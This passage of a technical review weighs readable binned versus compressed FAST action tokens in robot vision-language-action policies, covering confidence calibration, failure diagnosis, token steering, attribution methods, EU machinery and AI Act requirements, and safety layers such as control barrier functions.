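Better calibration also doesn't necessarily produce better warnings. A policy that succeeds in half its trials and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help predict which trials will fail. Correcting each dimension separately can change which trials get the lowest confidence, so it might also improve failure detection, but Zollo and Zemel evaluated it only by calibration error.

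Confidence was more useful at some points in a trial than at others. In OpenVLA's runs, the difference in confidence between successful and failed trials was usually largest about halfway through and had nearly vanished by the end. The model can still assign high confidence to the robot's next movement after a failure that can't be corrected. In one trial, confidence fell sharply before the gripper touched a wine bottle and knocked it over. A rule that stops the arm when confidence is low near an object could have prevented this, but it would also have stopped some successful trials.

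### Finding the cause

People now diagnose robot failures mainly from video and from records of the scene. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, ran two VLAs on LIBERO-90, whose tasks were not in their fine-tuning data. One annotator watched the failures and sorted the failing instructions into four types:

| Type of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
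| Misunderstands a description such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Picks the wrong object although the instruction names it directly | 25% | 22% |
| Reaches the right target but moves too far, too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Completes one step and abandons the next | 5% | 7% |

These figures suggest a limit to what tokens could reveal. The size of the movement is wrong only in the third row, so a binned token would contain the mistake only in that case. When the robot reaches for the wrong bowl, for example, its tokens describe a well-executed reach. Even in the third row, a person has to know where the object is to see that a downward movement of 30 mm is too short.

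Automatic methods also need information about the scene. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) describes a model that looks for the cause of a failure in video, examining more frames around the times when the arm starts, stops or turns and when the gripper opens or closes. These changes only show where to look. A closed gripper moving away is evidence of an empty grasp only if the object is still on the table. For simulated human figures, *HumanCLAW* (2026) uses fixed rules to assign causes, based on distances, contacts and what was in view as well as the actions. Zhu and colleagues warn that when their detector attributes a rise in risk to certain movements, the attribution explains the risk score, not the physical cause of the failure.

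An experiment could test directly whether readable tokens help. Researchers would train the same VLA once with binning and once with FAST, plant known faults in both versions, and ask engineers to find them. The faults should include some that tokens might reveal and some that they probably would not:

| Planted fault | Evidence in the records |
|---|---|
| The decoder reverses sideways movements | Tokens command a movement to the left, but the decoded action goes right |
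| Some training demonstrations close the gripper too early | Tokens and decoded actions both show the early closing |
| Someone has moved the camera | The arm misses, but neither record shows why |
| No planted fault | Ordinary failures only |

The decoded actions alone don't show that the reversed decoder is at fault. An engineer could use a table to find the mismatch between binned tokens and actions, but would need a working copy of the decoder to do the same with FAST tokens.

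For each version of the policy, some engineers would get only the video and the decoded actions, and others would also get the tokens. The researchers would record how long each diagnosis took and whether the engineer identified the right component, dimension and moment. They would then measure how much adding the tokens improves diagnosis, and whether binned tokens improve it more than FAST tokens do. Comparing the two policies directly would be misleading, since one might fail in more obvious ways. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% would take about 80 diagnoses per group, and more if each engineer handles several cases.

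The simulated runs would take little compute. *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026) compares tokenizers within the same four-billion-parameter model, from matching starting states. Its 3,500 runs took 113.6 GPU-hours, or about two minutes each. Most of the effort would go into training the policies and recruiting engineers.

### Correcting a robot through compressed tokens

The best evidence on correction comes from Token Steering, which Chan and Kao presented in June 2026. It lets a person guide π0-FAST with six keys for left, right, forward, back, up and down. When the user presses a key, a program encodes a short movement in that direction as FAST tokens. As in the earlier four-block test, the policy has to begin with the first few of these tokens and then generates the rest itself. The method needs no further training.

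In that test, two tokens at the start of the sequence steered the robot reliably, while a single token or a pair inserted later worked less well. Inserting more tokens made the movement less efficient. The straight-line distance to the block was 66% of the path travelled with two tokens and 56% with six, and the arm sometimes overshot.

Steering also corrected mistakes about which object to pick up. For two of four instructions, including one to pick up the green cube, the unaided policy always chose the wrong block. With steering, it succeeded every time, and the inserted tokens made up less than a quarter of all tokens.

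Seven users then tried the method on two household tasks, with four inserted tokens per key press. In one, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Success rose from 10.0% to 72.5%, and the median time fell from 74 to 42 seconds. In the other, the robot had to swap two sponges, using an empty plate as a temporary spot, and the score rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The unaided policy never completed the swap, so its 16.7% is credit for partial progress. The policy has no memory of earlier images, so the users had to remember where each sponge had started.

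The users could change what the robot did by changing its FAST tokens, even though they couldn't have read any of them. This counts against the claim that compressed tokens are opaque in every sense that matters. The users needed only a program that translates a direction into tokens and a policy that continues sensibly from them. Chan and Kao noticed that the policy closed the drawer gently, although each key stood for a fixed speed.

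The only baseline for steering was the unaided policy. Some of the improvement comes from having a person involved at all, and users might have done as well by controlling the arm directly or adjusting the policy's decoded actions.

The method also sets only the arm's overall direction for about a second, not the position of one joint at one moment. To make the gripper close one step earlier, a program could decode the chunk, change one number and encode it again, but this would replace the policy's output instead of guiding it. With binning, the program would only have to change one token.

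Precise corrections don't require readable tokens either. Kwon and colleagues corrected π0.5, which controls the robot without action tokens, by adding a small adjustment to its decoded actions. A person watches a failed run and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a dimension, direction, size and time window, and a program applies the adjustment in later runs.

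After Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a real robot arm, one written correction per group of ten trials raised success at picking and placing familiar objects from 10 out of 30 trials to all 30, in each of two conditions. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials with or without a correction, because the policy abandoned the task after at most one step. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so other people's corrections might work less well.

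A precise correction can also do harm if a program applies it where it isn't needed. In a simulated task with a microwave, one correction fixed 5 of 9 failed runs but caused 8 of the 41 that would have succeeded to fail. Binned tokens might reduce this problem. A policy that generates them one by one can adapt the rest of the chunk to a changed token, whereas π0.5 can react to an added adjustment only at its next observation. Neither team tested corrections to binned tokens.

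## Whether attribution after training makes readable tokens unnecessary

People can correct a robot by adjusting its decoded actions, and they can also try to explain its behavior by analyzing those actions. Post-hoc attribution estimates, after training, how much each input or internal part of a model contributed to an output. An engineer can apply it to the decoded motion to investigate why the arm moved left without knowing which tokens encoded the movement. The engineer can either differentiate the policy's probabilities, or change its inputs and see how the motion changes. If the results are reliable, a developer has less reason to accept a lower success rate in exchange for readable tokens.

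### Gradients through discrete tokens

A gradient measures how much an output would change if each input changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives it for all inputs at once. Tokens complicate this because a slightly different image either changes a token or leaves it the same, so the engineer has to differentiate a probability instead. With binning, the score of a single token

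s_i = log p(c_i | c_1, …, c_{i−1}, o)

already refers to one part of the motion. The gradient of s_i shows which image patches made the policy more or less likely to choose, say, this sideways movement at this step.

A FAST token has no such score for a single action. Since each action is a weighted sum of cosine coefficients, the engineer can combine the effects on the coefficients using the same weights. In the earlier four-step gripper example, the effect of an image patch on the last action is

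0.25·g_0 − 0.46·g_1 + 0.35·g_2 − 0.19·g_3,

where g_k is its effect on coefficient k. But the coefficients come from discrete tokens, so g_k is defined only for an average over the token sequences the policy might produce. If A(c) is the action that sequence c decodes to, the average action and its gradient are

E[A] = Σ_c p(c | o) · A(c),

∇E[A] = Σ_c p(c | o) · A(c) · ∇log p(c | o).

There are about 10^87 possible sequences of 29 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, so the engineer has to sample them. Each sample requires a full decoding and a backward pass, and an estimate from few samples is noisy. The second formula requires only the decoded action, so it also works for learned codebooks.

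Binning's advantage here is smaller than it appears, because s_i is computed with the earlier tokens held fixed. If the image has already led the policy to go left, the gradient of a later sideways token's score may attribute almost nothing to the image. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, found this problem in vision-language models that reason in words before answering. In one example, where the model's answer depended on an officer's cap, direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches, while adding up all the paths through the intermediate words ranked it second.

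The engineer therefore also has to average over the earlier tokens to measure an input's total effect on a binned action. Parallel decoding in a single pass avoids this because no token depends on another. One backward pass then gives the exact gradient of an action's average value.

### Changing the input and decoding again

Attribution by intervention needs no gradients. The engineer blurs part of the image or changes a word in the instruction, decodes a new chunk, and measures how much the new motion differs from the original, without using the tokens in the calculation. To examine one joint at one moment, they compare only that entry in the two decoded chunks.

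Comparing tokens instead could mislead, because two FAST sequences can look very different even if the motions are similar. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) shows that a little noise in a motion leaves FAST's grouping of coefficients intact, but more noise makes the tokenizer regroup the sequence, which inserts and deletes many tokens.

The cost is the number of interventions multiplied by the time per chunk. With 100 interventions and the decoding speeds given earlier for an RTX 5090 card, explaining one second of LIBERO motion takes:

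| Decoding | Time per chunk | 100 interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Binning, one token at a time | 984 ms | 98 s |
| FAST | 242 ms | 24 s |
| Binning, all tokens in one pass | 108 ms | 11 s |

Running several altered inputs together would shorten all these times, but a policy that generates readable tokens one by one would still take the longest of the three to explain this way. If the policy samples its tokens or starts from random noise, the engineer has to reuse the same random numbers in every run, or chance differences will look like effects of the input.

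### A score for every image patch

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, used interventions to score image patches. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) comes from 100 random masks, each of which blurs about 30% of the patches. For patch i,

ISS_i = (1 / (N·q)) · Σ_k h_i^(k) · ‖A^(k) − A‖²,

where N is the number of masks and q is the share of patches that a mask blurs. The factor h_i^(k) is 1 if mask k blurs patch i and 0 otherwise. A is the original motion and A^(k) is the motion with mask k. The score is roughly the average change in motion over the runs with patch i blurred. Even a patch with no influence gets a positive score, because the other blurred patches change the motion in those runs, so only the ranking is meaningful.

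They use this ranking to calculate the Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR), which is the share of the highest-scoring patches that lies in irrelevant parts of the scene, such as walls, reflections or unrelated objects. The highest-scoring patches are the top-ranked ones that together make up 10% of the total score.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on these and 23 new ones. It succeeded in 59.1% of trials on the familiar tasks and 24.0% on the new ones. Tasks with a higher NMR had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.77. This is strong, but they chose the 10% threshold because it gave the strongest correlation of the five they tried. The correlation also combines familiar and new tasks. An unfamiliar task may both lower success and make the policy's attention to the scene less focused, so the correlation doesn't prove that reliance on the background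 causes the failures.

In another test, they altered only the background of 1,000 episodes and checked whether the maps changed more when the robot's actions changed more. Across three kinds of alteration, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.78 for ISS, and between 0.49 and 0.64 for maps based on the network's attention weights. The test somewhat favours ISS because ISS is itself calculated from changes in the action.

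An ISS map takes 5.18 seconds to compute, compared with 0.079 seconds for one ordinary prediction, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it for offline analysis. π0.5 controlled the robot with continuous actions in all these tests. An engineer can therefore find influential parts of an image even when the policy outputs no tokens.

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) compared interventions with gradients in four navigation policies. It computed the gradients from the average log-probability of the whole output sequence, a score that exists for any tokenizer but can't single out one joint or moment. People marked the image regions they thought mattered at 200 decision points. With ISS, 48% to 66% of the highest-scoring 1% of pixels lay in these regions, compared with 42% to 52% with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between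 a corrupted input and the real one. The difference nearly disappeared for the top half of all pixels. Agreement with people is also an imperfect test, since a policy may depend on something a person considers irrelevant.

### Following an input through a whole episode

ISS measures only the next chunk of motion. A small change in that chunk can make the task fail ten seconds later, while the robot may recover from a large one. Kim and Park (2026) therefore rerun complete episodes in *IMPACT-VLA*. They take one successful run of OpenVLA-OFT and divide it into phases where its movements change markedly. The policy has four inputs: an outside camera, a wrist camera, the robot's own state and the instruction. Each combination of phase and input forms a block. To remove a block, they replace the input during that phase with an average image, an average state or an empty instruction, then let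 the simulated robot continue to the end of the episode.

A block's contribution is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among participants. The program puts the blocks in random order, restores them one at a time, and records how much each one changes task success. The average over many orders is

φ_b = (1/L) Σ_l [V(blocks before b, and b) − V(blocks before b)],

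where V is 1 if the rerun succeeds and 0 if it fails, and L is the number of random orders. Kim and Park use 128. A task with five phases has 20 blocks and needs 128 × 21 = 2,688 episodes. Trying every combination would take over a million. At OpenVLA-OFT's 73 ms per chunk, the policy alone would compute for up to two hours per task, without counting the simulation. On a real robot, someone would also have to restore the same starting scene thousands of times and let the arm move with missing inputs.

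In 25 of 30 LIBERO tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next. On the goal suite, for example, the instruction mattered most early, and the wrist camera and the robot's state gained importance later. Kim and Park tested the rankings by removing only the top one to five blocks, and then by keeping only those blocks. Higher scores are better in both columns:

| Ranking method | Loss of success without the top blocks | Success gained with only the top blocks |
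|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The change in the immediate action, which resembles what ISS measures, was clearly worse for identifying what the task needed. But removing one block at a time found the critical inputs about as well as the full method, with a small fraction of the computation. The low scores in the last column mean that a few blocks are rarely enough for success.

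A block's importance also depends on what else the policy can use. For pairs of blocks that partly substitute for each other, the later one added 2.5 percentage points to the success rate when the earlier one was present and 8.2 when it was missing. Rankings also varied with the type of replacement image, and those based on average, grey, blurred and noisy images correlated at 0.73 to 0.82. The method also starts from a successful run, whereas an accident investigator has a failed one.

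### Real and approximate patching

Engineers can also intervene inside the network. In activation patching, they run the policy with the correct instruction and again with a corrupted one, such as "right" in place of "left". They then repeat the corrupted run but insert the internal values of one layer from the correct run. The layer's effect is

M(corrupted run with the layer's correct values) − M(corrupted run),

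where M measures the error in the predicted action. A large effect means that the layer carries information that matters for the action. Each layer and position needs a separate run.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between a layer's correct and corrupted values by the gradient of M in the corrupted run:

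(a_correct − a_corrupted) · ∇M.

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the corrupted and correct values. A unit of the kind described earlier turns negative inputs into zero. If its corrupted input is −1 and its correct input is 2, inserting the correct value raises the output from 0 to 2. But the gradient at −1 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

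*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) compared attribution patching with real patching on LIBERO data. The effects from the two methods correlated at 0.946 in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 but at only 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. The estimates for π0.5 were worst in the early layers, which have more nonlinear steps between them and the output. When the instruction reversed a direction, attribution patching estimated effects near zero in four layers of π0.5, while real patching showed strongly negative ones. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097.

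An engineer who trusted the low-compute method because it worked on GR00T would therefore have drawn wrong conclusions about π0.5. Both models generate continuous actions by flow matching, so tokens did not cause the failure, and making them readable would not necessarily prevent it. Engineers can guard against it by repeating the important measurements with real patching. Wulff and Cangelosi did this for selected layers and still found that the early ones reacted most to changes in the instruction.

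### Formal limits

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular attribution methods can fail even when calculated exactly. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, it treats each function as if it stood alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

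Suppose a policy depends on the brightness of one image patch, which can run from 0 to 1 and is now 0.6. The arm moves 10 mm further left than it would with a black patch. With the black patch as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the brightness a contribution of 10 mm for all three of these policies:

| How the leftward movement depends on brightness | Effect of a slightly brighter patch |
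|---|---|
| Rises to 10 mm at 0.3, then stays constant | None |
| Rises steadily | Further left |
| Rises to 20 mm at 0.3, then falls | Less far left |

The contribution alone can't tell the engineer which policy the robot has. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any test based only on such contributions. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects a given behaviour, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly rules the behaviour out, both for the least favourable model. They prove that

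specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which a coin toss also achieves.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around its present value, with some of the baseline outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the present input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as moderately sized neural networks can. The result concerns the worst case within that class, so it doesn't prove that attribution fails on a particular trained policy. However, in experiments with trained networks on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method tested was near chance on images.

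Binning doesn't avoid the theorem, which applies to a readable token's score as it does to any other output. The theorem doesn't cover ISS, whose scores don't add up to a difference in output, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that masking methods like it also lack guarantees. IMPACT-VLA's Shapley values only compare a present input with a replaced one, so they can't show whether a slightly different camera image would have changed the outcome.

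Repeated testing is guaranteed to reveal whether a model reacts to an input, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly and the test makes enough random changes to that input. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in input with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Testing one decision would take 26 minutes at π0.5's 79 ms per prediction, and five and a half hours with binned tokens at 984 ms per chunk. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could test a whole image this way. Rudin's warning that explanations may misdescribe a model can thus be stated precisely for some methods, while direct experiments avoid the problem but require many runs.

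### Reading and steering internal features

Other researchers look for concepts inside the network. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* tested whether the word-like patterns in a VLA's layers affect its movements, by fixing the activity of small groups of units associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". In OpenVLA, which uses binned tokens, the "fast" groups produced movements 28% larger on average than the "slow" ones. In π0-FAST, which uses compressed tokens, the "slow" and "low" groups had the intended effect on a real arm, but "fast" and "high" changed little. The method therefore works to some extent with both kinds of token, but the models, tasks and robots differed, so the results don't show which kind makes steering easier.

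Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's internal values during one task, then inserted them while the policy faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 then repeated the first task's movement 99.6% of the time. In tests on a real arm, they moved the first task's object 10 to 15 cm before inserting the values, and the gripper went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. The inserted values apparently encoded a path to a fixed place rather than the idea of picking up that object. In such a trial, binned tokens would record the reach towards empty space, but not the reason for it.

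The same study shows that a network can contain information it hardly uses. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the late layers of every language-driven model with over 99% accuracy. Yet, as in the tests by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed its instruction on LIBERO's object suite, where it succeeded in 96% of trials with an empty instruction. An engineer who relied on the classifier alone would wrongly conclude that the policy was following its instructions.

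Grant and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One version reproduced over 95% of the variation in π0.5's activity, but when they replaced the original activity with this reconstruction, the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. A version that kept each action position separate preserved most of the original success rate. An explanation can therefore account for nearly all of a network's activity and still omit information the policy needs to complete its tasks.

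For the original OpenVLA, replacing a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction reduced success to zero at every layer except the last. Grant and colleagues attribute this to small errors that push the policy into wrong bins. A neighbouring bin changes an action very little, so the errors must either have been larger or have built up as the robot moved. Readable output tokens didn't make this policy's internals easier to study. FAST's tokens are also discrete and might have the same problem, but the study did not include them.

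No published study seems to have compared the quality of attributions across action tokenizers. In the closest study, *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise the verb in an instruction, such as "push" or "fold", from the robot's motion. The original motions carried 1.26 bits of information about the verb. Binned, FAST and learned tokens all carried less, and the loss generally grew with compression. This measures what a classifier can recover from tokens but doesn't identify which inputs caused them.

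Li and colleagues also trained a tokenizer to preserve the information in the instruction, and some of its codes came to represent mainly one kind of action, such as flipping. Policies that used it succeeded in 71.9% of simulated trials, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary learned codebook and 31.2% for FAST. Codes can therefore become somewhat more meaningful to people while the policy's performance improves, but a code still doesn't specify a movement that someone could look up.

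A direct comparison would need a policy whose behaviour has a known cause. Researchers could add a coloured marker to the training scenes that always indicates which way to pass an obstacle, train the same backbone once with binning and once with FAST, and confirm that moving the marker changes both robots' paths. They could then check how often each attribution method identifies the marker, and how much time and compute it takes.

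### Explanations and records

Attribution can identify what in the scene or instruction made the robot act as it did, which readable tokens don't show. For that purpose, an engineer can use compressed tokens, or no tokens at all, provided they check the attribution with real interventions.

Attribution after training can't replace a record made while the robot acts. Suppose π0.5 runs for eight hours and predicts a new chunk 2.5 times per second, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Computing an ISS map for each of its 72,000 predictions would take about 104 hours. An operator would therefore explain only selected moments, perhaps those that a failure detector flags. To do so later, they need the camera images, the instruction, the robot's state, the exact network weights and any random numbers the policy used. If one of these is missing, the rerun may produce a different movement, and the attribution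 would then explain that movement instead of the original one.

Logging decoded actions gives an exact record with little overhead for any tokenizer, and the probabilities of binned tokens can help an engineer interpret an attribution map. In the earlier example of a cup in the gripper's way, going left was barely more probable than going right. Blurring a patch of bare wall might be enough to make the robot go right instead, which would give the wall a high ISS. An engineer who also had the recorded probabilities would see that the choice was nearly even and would not conclude from the map that the robot steers by the wall.

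## Which deployments would justify a slower or weaker policy

Whether readable tokens justify a weaker policy depends on who would read them and what that person needs to find out. An auditor checks a working robot for unsafe behaviour, an investigator explains an accident, and a certifier decides whether a robot is safe enough to sell. Most of the records they need are available with any tokenizer:

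| Task | Question | Main records | Does the tokenizer matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety audit | Does the robot stay within its limits, and how close does it come to breaking them? | Sensor log, decoded actions | Mainly for token probabilities |
| Accident investigation | What did the robot do, and what caused it? | Sensor log, decoded actions, camera images, attribution | Mainly for decoding errors |
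| Certification | Will the robot stay safe in foreseeable conditions? | Risk assessment, tests of protective functions | Only if the policy itself performs a protective function |

### Audits and accident investigations

An auditor has to start with the sensor log, because neither tokens nor decoded actions show exactly how the arm moved. In the real-robot tests by Shirai and colleagues, the policy set 20 target positions per second, and a separate controller running 1,000 times per second moved the joints towards them. An arm can lag behind its target or push against an obstacle. The decoded actions then help the auditor work out whether a dangerous movement came from the policy or the controller.

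With binning, an auditor does know before the robot moves the largest movement the policy can command in one step, because every token stands for a value within a fixed range. FAST has no such limit, and in the earlier gripper example, rounding alone produced a command of 1.04 in a range that ends at 1. But a developer can set the same limit for any tokenizer by capping the decoded values.

Binning also provides token probabilities without extra computation, but they barely predicted OpenVLA's failures, so an auditor couldn't rely on them to find dangerous moments.

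An investigator can look into why an arm hit a technician's hand without readable tokens. The sensor log shows where the arm was, and the decoded actions show whether the policy commanded the movement. The camera images show whether the hand was visible. If it was, the investigator can remove it from the images and rerun the policy to see whether the hand affected the movement.

A token log can show a decoding error that isn't visible in the decoded actions. In the setup that Dong and colleagues describe, when a FAST sequence decodes to the wrong length, the policy holds the arm still for the whole chunk, which looks like a deliberate stop. Shirai and colleagues' program instead discards the sequence and runs the policy again on the next observation. A developer can distinguish these errors from deliberate stops by logging every decoding error. With binning, the error can't occur as long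 as the policy outputs the right number of action tokens.

### What laws and standards require

The main European laws and robot standards call for logs, tested limits and protective functions, but none explicitly requires a policy's internal representation to be readable.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most industrial robots but exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. Its strictest rules on autonomy apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on safety-related decisions by software that performs a safety function, and the manufacturer must ensure these data remain available for a year. A separate log of interventions and safety software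 versions must cover five years after each software upload.

The one-year record covers the safety system, which may be separate from the VLA. If a conventional program stops the arm near people, the record would cover that program's decisions, such as when it intervened and which measurements it used. The record would include the VLA's decisions only if the VLA itself performed the safety function. In that case, the manufacturer might also face the stricter assessment that the Regulation prescribes for self-evolving safety functions based on machine learning. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a VLA whose weights stay fixed after training.

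The European Union comes closest to requiring readability in the Regulation's ergonomics rules. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate to its operators, in a comprehensible way, what it is going to do and why. A stream of 105 binned tokens per second would hardly be comprehensible and would leave out the reason. A screen showing the planned path would make the movement clearer and would work with any tokenizer. The same rules call for designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which counts against having a person read tokens while the robot works.

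The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically (Article 12) and providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19). Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A robot policy's output is a movement, so a clear display of the decoded motion could plausibly meet the Article 13 requirement.

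In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct duties. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules, including those on logs and transparency, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Act's own duties start on the same date for high-risk AI in other regulated products, and on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses it lists separately, such as biometric identification. The Commission could still write more specific transparency rules for robots, so a manufacturer planning for 2028 can't yet know every detail.

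The 2026 amendment also clarifies what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Automation alone is not a safety function, but a VLA that sorts parcels might still qualify if its failure could injure someone. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to give the protective task to a separate system, because they can then more easily argue that a failure of the VLA alone would not endanger anyone.

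International standards also focus on protective functions. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and one for the complete application around it. It covers functions such as emergency stops, speed limits and keeping a safe distance from people, which apply to the robot's motion whichever program produces it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It discusses transparency as one property of an AI system that affects risk, and it covers using safety functions without AI to protect people from equipment that an AI system controls.

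### Certifying a safety layer

Nobody can test a network with billions of parameters in every scene it might encounter. A manufacturer can instead ask a certifier to examine a much smaller program that checks or limits the decoded motion. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, describes a design in which a fast loop corrects dangerous movements while a language model in a slower loop translates safety rules into formal logic.

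Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present a safety layer called AEGIS and test it on π0.5, which controls the robot without action tokens. A vision-language model first names the obstacle most likely to get in the way. An object detector and depth cameras locate it, and the program encloses the obstacle and the gripper in separate ellipsoids. The gap between the two ellipsoids is h. At every control step, the policy proposes a velocity u_vla, and AEGIS chooses the closest velocity that satisfies a safety condition:

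u_safe = argmin_u ‖u − u_vla‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

A function h used in this way is called a control barrier function. Hu and colleagues set α(h) to 10h per second, so the gripper can approach the obstacle at up to 50 cm/s when the gap is 5 cm and up to 10 cm/s when it is 1 cm. The permitted speed falls to zero as the gap closes, so the gripper can come close but never touch. The calculation uses only the decoded velocity and the objects' positions, so it works with any tokenizer.

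They tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a version of 16 LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. Over 1,600 episodes, with the arm free to move and rotate, the results were:

| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task success, all suites | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Task success, long tasks only | 54.3% | 46.3% |

Overall success rose partly because collisions can ruin a task, for example when a fallen obstacle hides the target. Success on long tasks fell, however. Avoiding an obstacle can move the arm to positions rare in the training data, such as unusual heights, and the policy may not recover. The correction takes only 0.356 milliseconds per step.

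Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids representing them fully enclose both and the obstacle has been identified correctly. In the tests, collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes, mainly because the vision system selected the wrong obstacle, located it incorrectly or underestimated its size. Other parts of the arm, which AEGIS doesn't protect, also hit things occasionally. A certifier would therefore need to examine the cameras and the obstacle detection closely, but could largely ignore the tokenizer.

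A safety program can also influence a policy while it generates a movement. It can block dangerous values if the policy uses binned tokens, but something similar is possible without tokens. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier condition into flow matching and reports no collisions in 82.8% of episodes and 81.6% task success on SafeLIBERO.

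### How many failures better diagnosis must prevent

A separate safety layer can limit harm, but it doesn't repair the policy. Readable tokens could still be worth a lower success rate if they helped engineers find and fix enough faults. Suppose the readable policy fails in a share f_r of trials and the compressed one in a share f_c. The two draw level when fixes remove the share

r = 1 − f_c / f_r

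of the readable policy's failures. With the full LIBERO dataset, Shirai and colleagues' binned policy failed in 10.5% of trials and the one with rebuilt FAST in 7.6%. Better diagnosis would have to remove 1 − 7.6/10.5, or about 28%, of the binned policy's failures. Other comparisons give very different results:

| Comparison | Binning fails | Compressed policy fails | Failures to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
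| Shirai and colleagues, all data, rebuilt FAST | 10.5% | 7.6% | 28% |
| Shirai and colleagues, all data, TOAST | 10.5% | 8.6% | 18% |
| Shirai and colleagues, a sixteenth of the data, rebuilt FAST | 62.2% | 65.6% | None |
| Shirai and colleagues, a sixteenth of the data, TOAST | 62.2% | 57.2% | 8% |
| ActionCodec study, FAST | 46.6% | 9.4% | 80% |

The 80% comes from the comparison in which Dong and colleagues' binning policy trained unusually poorly, so 28% is the better guide for a well-trained policy. A developer with very few demonstrations might give up little or nothing by choosing binning.

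The formula favours readable tokens because it assumes that nobody fixes the compressed policy's faults. Engineers can diagnose faults from video and decoded actions with any tokenizer. If they removed 30% of the FAST policy's failures this way, its failure rate would drop from 7.6% to 5.3%. They would then have to remove 49% of the binned policy's failures to match that rate.

Readable tokens may be unable to help that much. By Kwon and colleagues' count, a binned token would have contained the mistake in only 23% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, and fixing all of those failures would still fall short of 28%. The comparison is rough because the policies and tasks differed from those in Shirai and colleagues' study.

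The break-even figures also treat all simulated failures as equally harmful, but on a real robot some failures are more harmful than others. In one of Shirai and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to take a slice of toast out of a toaster. If it lifted the toaster as well, the researchers stopped it for safety and counted the trial as a failure, just as if it had run out of time. A success can involve harm too. In Hu and colleagues' tests, π0.5 completed 57.8% of its tasks but avoided collisions in only 17.1% of episodes, so at least 40.7% of episodes combined a success with a collision.

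To see how unequal harm changes the result, take 10,000 trials, in which the binned policy fails 1,050 times and the FAST policy 760 times. Let a minor failure cost 1 unit and a severe one, such as an injury, cost 100 or 1,000. Assume also that engineers can use readable tokens to prevent only severe failures. The table shows how many they must prevent for the two policies to have the same total cost:

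| Cost of a severe failure | Each policy has 10 severe failures | 1% of each policy's failures are severe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 of 10 | 5.8 of 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 of 10 | 3.2 of 10.5 |

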